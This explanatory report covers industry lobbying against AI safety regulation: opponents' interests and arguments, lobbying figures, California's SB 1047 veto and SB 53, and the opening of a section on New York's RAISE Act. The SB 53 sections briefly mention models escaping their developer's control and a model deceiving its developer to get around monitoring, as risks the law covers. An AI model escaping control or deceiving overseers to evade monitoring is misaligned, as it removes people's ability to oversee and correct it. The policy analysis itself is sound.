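# Industry opposition to AI safety regulation, and how safety-focused firms could make oversight last

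## Who opposes AI safety regulation, and why

AI safety regulation requires companies to find, disclose and limit the dangers of the AI systems they build. Most of the disputed rules concern frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that train the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators often identify these developers by the amount of computation used to train a model, and a common threshold is 10^26 operations. The dangers include cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that act outside their operators' control.

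Since 2023, lawmakers in California, New York, Colorado, the European Union and Washington, D.C. have considered such rules or similar ones. Each time, investors, technology companies and trade associations have tried to block, weaken or delay them, while a few companies in the industry have supported them. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. Instead, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta made an agreement at the White House on 29 September 2026, promising internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Five weeks later, Democrats won both houses of Congress.

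Supporters of regulation want durable oversight, meaning outside checks on developers that stay in force and are still applied after lobbying, lawsuits, and changes of government or company policy. Their chances of getting it depend a good deal on who opposes them and what those opponents expect to lose.

### Kinds of rule and what they cost

The rules under debate fall into five kinds, and they cost a developer very different things.

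| Kind of rule | Money | Delay | Disclosure | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency: publish a safety plan | Staff time; little extra if the company already has a plan | Almost none | Methods and risk limits become public, to rivals too | Breaking a published plan can become an offence |
| Incident reporting | Monitoring and a reporting team | None before release | Failures reach a regulator and sometimes the public | A report can serve as evidence in a later case |
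| Audit by outsiders | Fees, staff time, secure access | Some, if the audit must come before release | Auditors see internal tests and systems | A bad finding puts the company on notice |
| Liability for harm | Insurance, reserves, extra testing | Indirect, through caution | Lawsuits can open internal documents | Potentially very large and hard to predict |
| Approval before release | Testing and an application | The most; a regulator controls the date | A regulator sees the product before customers do | Release without approval is an offence |

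The money spent on compliance is usually a large developer's smallest concern. Delay matters more, because a model that is the best on the market one month may have several rivals the next. Anthropic faced such a delay in June 2026, when the US government halted the launch of its Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. Release rules were among the industry's main lobbying issues the following month, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

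Bills often combine several kinds of rule, which makes it hard to tell which ones a company opposes. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) says that New York's RAISE Act, then awaiting the governor's signature, would make AI firms publish safety plans and disclose major incidents, and would prohibit the release of "high-risk models". A company could accept the safety plans and incident disclosures but still oppose the whole bill because of the prohibition.

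In negotiations over liability, lawmakers can offer a safe harbour, which gives a company full or partial legal protection if it meets a stated standard. Developers like the certainty, but critics think it lets companies escape liability too easily. AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the industry's political influence, objected to SB 813, a 2025 California bill, because developers could have used a certificate of safety to protect themselves from civil suits.

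Another dispute is over whether the federal government or the states should write the rules. Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. Broad preemption would eliminate all state AI laws, whatever Congress put in their place. Floor preemption would set a federal minimum that displaces weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones standing. Companies usually defend broad preemption with the patchwork argument, which holds that differing state laws cost so much to follow that one national rule should replace them. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has been reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only less stringent state laws. Her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes.

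### The opponents and their interests

Venture investors have the most to gain from an unregulated AI industry, though rules affect them least directly. A fund earns its return from the few companies that grow enormously, so its partners worry less about this year's compliance costs than about anything that might limit a future winner's growth or deter a buyer. Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen is a vocal opponent of AI regulation, first registered to lobby in Washington in the third quarter of 2023 and spent $120,000 that quarter (Axios, *Tech lobbying watch*, 2023). Two years later the firm was a leading donor to Leading the Future, a super PAC that had raised over $100 million. (A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.) Andreessen Horowitz says it would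 accept laws that punish harmful uses of AI, and a single federal framework. An affiliate of Leading the Future announced a $10 million advertising campaign for such a framework, including preemption of state laws.

Meta and the other large platforms put AI into products that billions of people already use, so a liability or incident-reporting rule could reach all of them. These companies also have older disputes with government over privacy, children's safety and content moderation, and to them a state AI law looks like another precedent in those disputes. Meta set up two super PACs of its own in 2025. *$653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists*, published by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, lists Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies that want blanket preemption. The group is an adversary of these companies, and its list groups together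 firms that may differ on detail. The rules Meta and Google have plainly accepted are the voluntary ones in the September accord.

Frontier developers bear most of the obligations directly, but they disagree about regulation. TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026) reported that OpenAI has pushed to stop states from passing their own AI laws while Anthropic has promoted tighter regulation. Both companies' positions have shifted over the years. Joseph Hoefer, chief AI officer at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* that Anthropic's lobbying money went mainly to export controls and safety standards, and OpenAI's to copyright, energy and data-centre infrastructure. Transparency rules are easier for both companies to accept than release approval or open-ended liability, since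 both already publish safety frameworks.

Chip makers do not train the models that most safety bills cover, so a safety law hurts Nvidia only if it slows Nvidia's customers down. Nvidia lobbies heavily on AI, but mainly over export controls, which affect it far more directly and are only loosely related to safety plans or audits. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Around the same time lawmakers dropped limits on such sales from the annual defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. Lau and colleagues note that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped. Members of Congress have since proposed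 a permanent ban on sales of the most advanced chips to China. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

Developers of open models publish the parameters of a trained model so that anyone can run or alter it. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer cannot monitor their use, patch their flaws or switch them off, as a company that serves a model from its own computers can. This makes some rules nearly impossible for open developers to follow. A duty to prevent misuse by later users, or liability for what those users do, may amount to a ban on open release. Open developers can still document and test a model before release, so they have less reason to resist rules that require this.

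Start-ups fear fixed costs. If compliance cost every company $1 million a year (an invented figure), a firm with $10 million in revenue would spend 10% of it, and a firm with $10 billion would spend 0.01%. Thresholds are the standard answer, and a law that applies only above 10^26 operations of training compute exempts nearly every start-up. Founders still object that a threshold can be lowered later, and that large suppliers and customers will pass their own obligations on to start-ups by contract. Start-ups will generally accept a rule with a high threshold and plain wording.

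Trade associations present these objections at hearings. Large technology companies back the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechNet and Chamber of Progress, all of which opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Working through an association lets a company oppose a bill without the embarrassment of signing the letter itself. Because regulation affects their members differently, associations tend to focus publicly on complaints all members share, such as cost, vague definitions and conflicting state laws. They typically propose a national standard instead, or voluntary guidance like that from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

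Some opponents, including politicians and scholars, have no product to protect. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and three days later he signed a new one against "barriers to American AI innovation". Eight Democratic members of Congress had raised a similar concern in 2024, when they wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom of California about what SB 1047 might do to the state's innovation economy. Politicians have jobs, tax revenue and donors to think about. The scholars and think-tank writers who resist new AI laws are defending a theory of government, and they have stated the case against regulation best.

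### The case against regulation

The most thorough version of this argument is by Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues that new technologies from the printing press onward have set off the same cycle of wonder, fear and hasty legislation, and that general law copes well enough without such legislation. Fraud law covers fraud committed with a chatbot, people injured by an AI system can sue for negligence, and contract and criminal law apply as before. Judges fit old principles to new facts one case at a time, after the facts are in, while legislators have to guess. Here Dickinson draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge needed for good central decisions is scattered among people in particular circumstances, where no authority can collect it.

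Researchers do not agree on how to measure whether a model is dangerous, so a test written into law today may be useless in two years. Statutes are also hard to correct. Dickinson describes "ossification", in which the procedures for changing a rule become so burdensome that agencies stop trying and outdated rules stay in place.

There is a good reply to the first half of this argument and a weaker one to the second. Courts award damages after the harm, which does little for victims of a catastrophe that no company could pay for. Plaintiffs also cannot easily prove negligence when only the developer knows what its tests showed. Ignorance about risk is a serious objection to a licensing test that freezes present methods, but much less so to incident reports, which are one way for regulators to learn about risk. Still, rules do ossify, and a drafter who relies on agencies to update them promptly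 risks leaving outdated rules in place.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes the fullest case that regulation would harm small entrants. It describes AI as a contested market in which five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, about ten more follow closely, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. It argues that burdensome rules could entrench the current leaders. R Street prefers private governance by standards bodies, insurers and competing certifiers, which lose business if their assurances prove worthless. One of its models is the credit-rating agency, but agencies paid by the issuers of mortgage securities gave many of those securities top ratings before the crash of 2008.

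Opponents also argue that if American developers have to wait for permission and Chinese developers do not, safety rules will give China the lead without making anyone safer. Leading the Future said the RAISE Act would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership." The argument's strength depends on how long a rule delays developers. A mandatory six-month wait would be a real handicap in a close race, but publishing a safety plan barely slows a developer down. The administration has also weakened its own use of the argument by approving the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies while arguing that regulation helps China.

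### Conviction and interest

Dickinson's argument would stand even if no AI company existed. It reflects a general view, applied to elevators and comic books as readily as to language models, which is roughly what sincere opposition looks like. An investor who says the same things may be just as sincere. People who think regulation stifles invention are more likely to become venture capitalists, and years of watching founders struggle with lawyers will not change their minds. Because an investor's beliefs and interests favor the same policy, nobody can tell from the words alone which of them motivates the opposition.

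Companies' conduct is better evidence of their motives, particularly when acting on principle would cost them money. Anyone who opposes government steering of the economy on principle ought to oppose government help too. Yet Amba Kak, co-executive director of AI Now, told the Financial Times, in remarks relayed by PYMNTS, that the lobbying offensive was as much about deterring regulation as about winning an industrial policy that supports the industry. Conduct can also test the patchwork argument. A company that objects only to the differences between state laws should welcome a federal law of similar strictness, and if it opposes that law too, it was objecting to the content all along.

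Companies that ask for regulation face the same suspicion. They may fear the technology, or they may have noticed that a rule would hurt a competitor more than it hurts them. In either case, the argument can be right whatever the motive, just as a self-interested lobbyist can be right that a definition is badly drafted.

### Capture cuts both ways

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered towards the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, claiming that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Bruce Yandle later described how "bootleggers and Baptists" together secured laws closing liquor shops on Sundays. The Baptists wanted to protect people's souls, while the bootleggers wanted less competition. R Street compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists and large developers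 to the bootleggers, but adds that the advocates may be wholly sincere.

Capture of this sort raises rivals' costs. In a law, it would take the form of obligations that fall on newcomers, or paperwork that only a big legal department can handle. Industry can also capture a rule by weakening it until it requires little. AI Now worries about this second kind, pointing out that the US and UK governments developed safety testing with companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic, which it sees as industry-led regulation. Officials might answer that few people outside the companies knew how to test such models. That is true, but this lack of outside expertise is also how governments start to depend on the companies.

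The bootlegger theory holds that large firms support regulation because it hurts smaller rivals. Frontier bills with high thresholds don't fit this theory well, because their burden falls on the largest firms, most of which also want federal law to override state laws. In the United States so far, there is stronger evidence that industry has weakened rules than that it has used them to crush small rivals. That could change if thresholds fell or if firms needed a licence to enter the market.

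### Why blocking is easier than passing

A bill needs a committee's approval, a majority in each chamber and a signature, and then it has to survive in court. Opponents can stop it at any of these five stages. If supporters had an 80 per cent chance at each stage, and the stages were independent, the bill's overall chance would be 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. Opponents who cut the odds at one stage to 40 per cent would lower the total to 16 per cent, while supporters who made one stage certain would raise it only to 41 per cent. Real stages are not independent, but opponents still have more to gain than supporters from changing the odds at a single stage.

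Even after a landslide, Democrats in the new Congress will not have enough seats to pass most bills or override a presidential veto on their own. They will hold 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes there to end debate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Democrats have at least 259 House seats.

Developers also have an advantage in organisation. Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a small group with a large stake will out-organise a large group whose members each have a little to lose. A developer facing a costly rule hires people to watch every amendment, while a voter with a general unease about AI does not. Lobbyists can also shape a bill without defeating it. *Capitol Hill Climbing* (cainhillier, 2026) explains that much of their value comes from gathering intelligence, suggesting changes to technical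 definitions and offering ready-made text, which narrows the options that legislators consider reasonable.

But inertia also protects state safety laws once they are enacted, just as it helped their opponents before. Broad preemption would require Congress to pass a bill, and by April 2026 it had failed there twice.

### What the lobbying filings show

Companies that lobby the US federal government report their spending every quarter, most recently for July to September 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each set a record. The table shows spending in millions of dollars. Its earlier figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per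 day* and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

| Company | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | nearly 6 | 5.9 |
| Nvidia | 1.9 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | just over 1 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 1 or less | 1.2 | 1.53 |

Meta's spending has hardly changed in a year, while Anthropic's has roughly doubled. The last three companies in the table spent a combined $5.79 million in the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives a higher total of about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia reporting under the tax code's definition of lobbying while the other two use the lobbying statute's. Whatever the full explanation, small differences between these companies' figures mean little.

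The totals also don't show which side the money supports. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) explains that a filing names the bills a company discussed but not whether the company wanted them to pass. The totals include $2.11 million from Anthropic, which lobbies for safety standards, among other things. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Some of the money also goes to issues other than AI safety. Anthropic's third-quarter filing covers children's online safety and data-centre electricity costs, and OpenAI's covers copyright. Spending on AI lobbying by all interests reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of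 AI* (2026). Part of that came from opponents of the AI companies, such as the recording industry's trade association, which paid lobbyists more than $1 million that year, mostly to defend copyright.

Federal lobbying filings omit election spending, most public advertising and the work of friendly research groups. For elections, Leading the Future alone has raised more than twenty times what Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together reported in lobbying for the quarter. Nonprofits of the type that US tax law calls 501(c)(4) can campaign on an issue, and pass money to super PACs, without naming their donors. Lobbying in Brussels is reported separately, and technology companies spend €151 million a year on it. The federal filings also exclude state lobbying, which is a large omission because the first American bill to put binding safety duties on frontier developers reached a governor's desk in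 California.

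## California: one safety bill vetoed, the next one signed

Scott Wiener, then a Democratic state senator from San Francisco and later a candidate for Congress, wrote both SB 1047 and the narrower SB 53. The legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

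### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Companies renting out enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill had to check who their customers were.

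Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, summed up most of this as having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That describes the paperwork requirements fairly, but it omits the ban on release and the duty to take reasonable care. A good written protocol would have helped a developer in court, but it would not have decided the case.

Wiener amended the bill repeatedly. An early draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), exempted developers from most duties if they determined, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model before it exists. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047* (2024), agreed that the provision was confusing and removed the exemption in June. The table compares the June version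 with the August text, as archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data.

| | June 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | Covered if fine-tuning used 3 × 10^25 operations | Covered only if fine-tuning also cost over $10 million |
| Shutdown | Training, the model itself, and altered copies the developer controls | Training, and only those models and copies the developer controls |
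| Audits | From 2028, a certificate from an accredited auditor before release | From 2026, a yearly independent audit, with no certificate needed for release |
| Duty | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Maximum fine for a violation that causes harm or an imminent threat | 10% of development cost without labour, then 30% | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
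| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | A nine-member board in an existing agency |

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, and developers can meet it more easily than they can give assurances about a technology nobody fully understands. Audits would have begun two years earlier under the August text, but an auditor could no longer delay a release. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

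### The campaign against it

The Senate passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that lobbying had become intense by July, and that Wiener said he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) set up a campaign website with a form letter for voters and a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Pirate Wires (2024) reported that the firm's chief legal officer then sent Wiener a 14-page rebuttal. In it, a16z (2024) called his aims laudable but predicted that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment".

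Google registered its position as "oppose unless amended", and Meta registered "concerns". OpenAI declared its opposition in August, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and could drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill. Elon Musk, who owned the frontier developer xAI, endorsed the bill.

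Academics took both sides. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would hurt university research and open models, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, supported it. The eight House Democrats who wrote to Newsom complained, among other things, that the bill tied developers to federal testing guidance that did not exist. Supporters answered in *Setting the Record Straight* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had issued guidance in July, and that the bill did not make it compulsory. As supporters said, the August text required developers only to "consider" such guidance, but it did require the state's own rules for auditors to be consistent with it.

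The most alarming claim was that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". It appeared in a letter from founders organised by Y Combinator, a start-up incubator. The Substack post *Lies and deception* correctly called this "flatly untrue". Earlier drafts did make developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a mistaken forecast would not count. a16z's account of the bill was more careful. It said that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the regulator could lead to a perjury charge, which was correct if the misrepresentation was deliberate. By August Wiener had removed the perjury penalty but kept a signed statement of compliance.

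Opponents had a better point about start-ups, at least in June. The $100 million threshold exempted nearly all of them, but the June version of the bill also covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 would cost $30 million. But computing gets cheaper, and after a tenfold fall in price the same rule would have covered a $3 million project. Wiener's $10 million floor for fine-tuning solved this. The state could adjust the operations threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could lower the $100 million threshold.

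Start-ups could still suffer indirectly, because many build their products on free open models. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, warned in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* that the bill would penalise companies for opening up their models. Critics often said the bill required a "kill switch", and Michigan Public (2024) still used the phrase when it reported the veto. By August the phrase was misleading, because the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control. A company could release an open model without having to switch off other people's copies.

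The complaint about liability was stronger. In an early version analysed by the Senate Judiciary Committee, a model could count as hazardous even if the danger appeared only after fine-tuning. Under the August text, developers still had to take reasonable care that fine-tuned copies of their models did not cause critical harm, until someone else spent enough on fine-tuning to become responsible. This was a serious legal risk for Meta, which gave away its most capable models, but not for small open developers, whose models fell far below the thresholds.

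### Anthropic's amendments

In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. The company wanted the state to act mainly after a catastrophe, or when one was imminent, rather than penalise developers earlier for precautions that officials thought inadequate. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also asked Wiener to remove the Frontier Model Division, the requirement that computing companies check their customers, and a duty to publish uniform prices. It wanted narrower protection for whistleblowers too.

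Wiener accepted much of this. The August text omits the division and the pricing rule, and it lists the quality of the protocol among the matters a court should consider. But it keeps the customer checks and the protection for employees who report an unreasonable risk even if their employer has broken no law.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this and still found some aspects worrying. The letter was weaker than an endorsement, although some commentators took it for one, and Newsom could veto the bill without contradicting it.

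### The veto message

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that SB 1047 singled out models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Industry had also made this argument. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet repeated it in a 2025 letter, calling it consistent with their position on SB 1047. The letter is reprinted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

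Newsom also accepted the argument that regulators should look at how people use a system. He complained that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and imposed stringent standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He shared the general worry about innovation and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

But he rejected the argument that states should not regulate AI. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that "bad actors" should face clear and enforceable consequences. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, or no role for California in national security risks. He said a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. OpenAI had argued the opposite a month earlier. He did not mention jail, kill switches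 or open models, the subjects of the loudest claims.

Newsom's objection that the bill left out smaller models fit badly with the rest of the campaign against it, because covering those models would have brought in more start-ups, which many opponents said they feared. His objection that the bill ignored where a model is used overlooked how the technology works. The same general-purpose system can draft an email and explain how to culture a pathogen, so its developer cannot judge the worst risks from the setting in which most customers use it. Newsom had a stronger case for seeking more evidence, because methods for testing such models were still new, and he appointed a group of experts to provide it.

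### The working group

Newsom chose three people to lead the group: Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

The experts advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older technology such as a search engine. They wanted developers to disclose more so that this danger could be assessed, and compared the developers' position with that of tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. They suggested requiring developers to report harmful incidents, letting users report them voluntarily, and protecting employees who reveal dangerous conduct that breaks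 no law. They also stressed the value of independent evaluation.

They partly supported Newsom's position on thresholds. They wrote that no single measure would be enough, and that lawmakers should be able to change the measures as well as the cutoffs. They were particularly wary of thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies can build influential and risky models, and they gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

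### What SB 53 requires

Wiener based SB 53 on this report, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch". Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

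A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. The law sets no standard for how good a framework must be, so a company that describes weak precautions and carries them out has complied.

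| | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Not prohibited |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
| Maximum fine | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
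| Changes to the compute threshold | By a state agency | By the legislature, on advice from a state department |

A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. But the Attorney General can seek it for a missing document or a broken promise, while the large fines in SB 1047 applied only to violations that had caused harm or an imminent threat.

SB 53 also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights, the parameters that make a copy usable, but SB 53 requires this only if the theft results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a foreign government had copied its best model would usually have no duty under this law to tell California. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring even if no one is injured, provided the deception happens outside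 a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

SB 53 had been stronger earlier in 2025. The committee listed the changes Wiener made to meet opponents' concerns. He removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, although the requirement matched the working group's emphasis on outside evaluation. He also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already added the $100 million threshold to spare smaller start-ups. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, so the law does not protect outside testers who report a danger.

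### Who supported SB 53 and who still objected

Anthropic endorsed the bill this time. It told the legislature that SB 53 relied on disclosure and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The company said it would prefer a federal law to a patchwork of state ones, but that development of powerful AI would not pause until Washington acted. It added that the bill would formalise what it and several rivals already did, and that without a legal duty, competition could lead developers to cut back their safety programmes. Anthropic therefore gave up little by endorsing the bill, although it did give up the freedom to stop publishing such disclosures. Labour unions, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and many AI safety organisations also supported the bill.

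The trade associations were less hostile than in 2024. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further. They thanked him for earlier changes and asked for 60 days for companies to correct a violation without penalty. They also called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and complained that the bill exempted small developers of dangerous models.

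In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 partly meets this request by letting the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules as a substitute if they are at least as strict. After the legislature passed the bill, Meta called it a step in the right direction with room for improvement.

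That same August, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which was one of the bill's sponsors. Among other things, OpenAI demanded his private messages about SB 53. It also subpoenaed several other nonprofits that had criticised the company, including the Midas Project, another supporter of the bill. Calvin went public in October and accused OpenAI of using litigation to intimidate its critics.

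The litigation was Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. Kwon said Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding groups that campaigned against it. This would justify questions about Encode's donors, but it explains less well why OpenAI needed a lawyer's messages about a state bill. Even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, said publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great". Nothing suggests that the subpoenas changed a vote, but answering one takes time and legal advice, which are scarce in a small organisation.

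### Why Newsom signed the second bill

Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the 2024 veto to objections from the tech industry. If that is right, SB 53 succeeded because it required less of the industry, and the text of the two bills supports this. Newsom had objected to a law aimed only at the largest models. SB 53 kept the same compute threshold and added a revenue test, against the advice of his own experts, so it should have been more objectionable to him on that point than SB 1047, yet he signed it. SB 53 left out SB 1047's ban on release, shutdown duty, audits and most of the potential fine.

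The working group gave Newsom the expert backing he had asked for. Because Li had opposed SB 1047, opponents could hardly dismiss the group's report as the work of that bill's supporters. But Wiener did not follow the report on every point. It stressed outside evaluation, yet he dropped the audits, which the industry had opposed.

The industry's split over SB 53 was mostly a result of the bill's weaker duties, so it only partly explains why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047. Frontier developers were already divided in 2024, when Musk endorsed SB 1047 and Anthropic gave it faint approval. Anthropic's full support in 2025 did let Newsom sign with a leading Californian AI company on his side, but Anthropic supported SB 53 largely because it preferred disclosure to mandates, and the trade associations softened their opposition for similar reasons.

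National politics had changed too. In 2024 Newsom could point to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was preparing guidance on national security risks. By September 2025 Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, and Republicans in Congress had tried to block state AI laws without passing safety rules of their own. Newsom had said that a lack of federal action would strengthen the case for a California law. As a Democrat with national ambitions, he also stood to gain from the contrast with Trump. In his signing statement he presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

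All of this changed within the same year, so nobody can measure each cause separately. The most likely explanation is that the report and the change in Washington gave Newsom reasons to sign some frontier AI law, and the lighter duties made this one acceptable. If Wiener had sent him SB 1047 again in 2025, its ban on release and its audits would probably have met the same resistance.

### The law in force

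SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Only the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking the law's main provisions, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Whistleblowers can, however, bring their own claims over retaliation. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* noted that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was offering contact details in the meantime.

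In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards its own published framework called for, which would have violated SB 53. OpenAI said it had complied. The Attorney General does not appear to have brought a case over this or any other alleged violation. Wiener said that month that it was too soon to judge the law, and that audits might return under California's next governor. But in September 2026 Newsom himself signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a framework for independent AI audits.

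Outsiders cannot easily tell how well developers are complying. Incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so an absence of news could mean that no incidents occurred, that developers reported them confidentially, or that they failed to report them. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an anonymised summary of incidents every year, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports.

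## New York's RAISE Act and the election spending that followed

Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. New York's legislature had already passed a bill that went further, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, a former computer engineer, sponsored it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after legislators agreed to replace most of its text with California's. By then Bores was running for Congress, and the AI industry's largest super PAC was already advertising against him.

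### The bill the legislature passed

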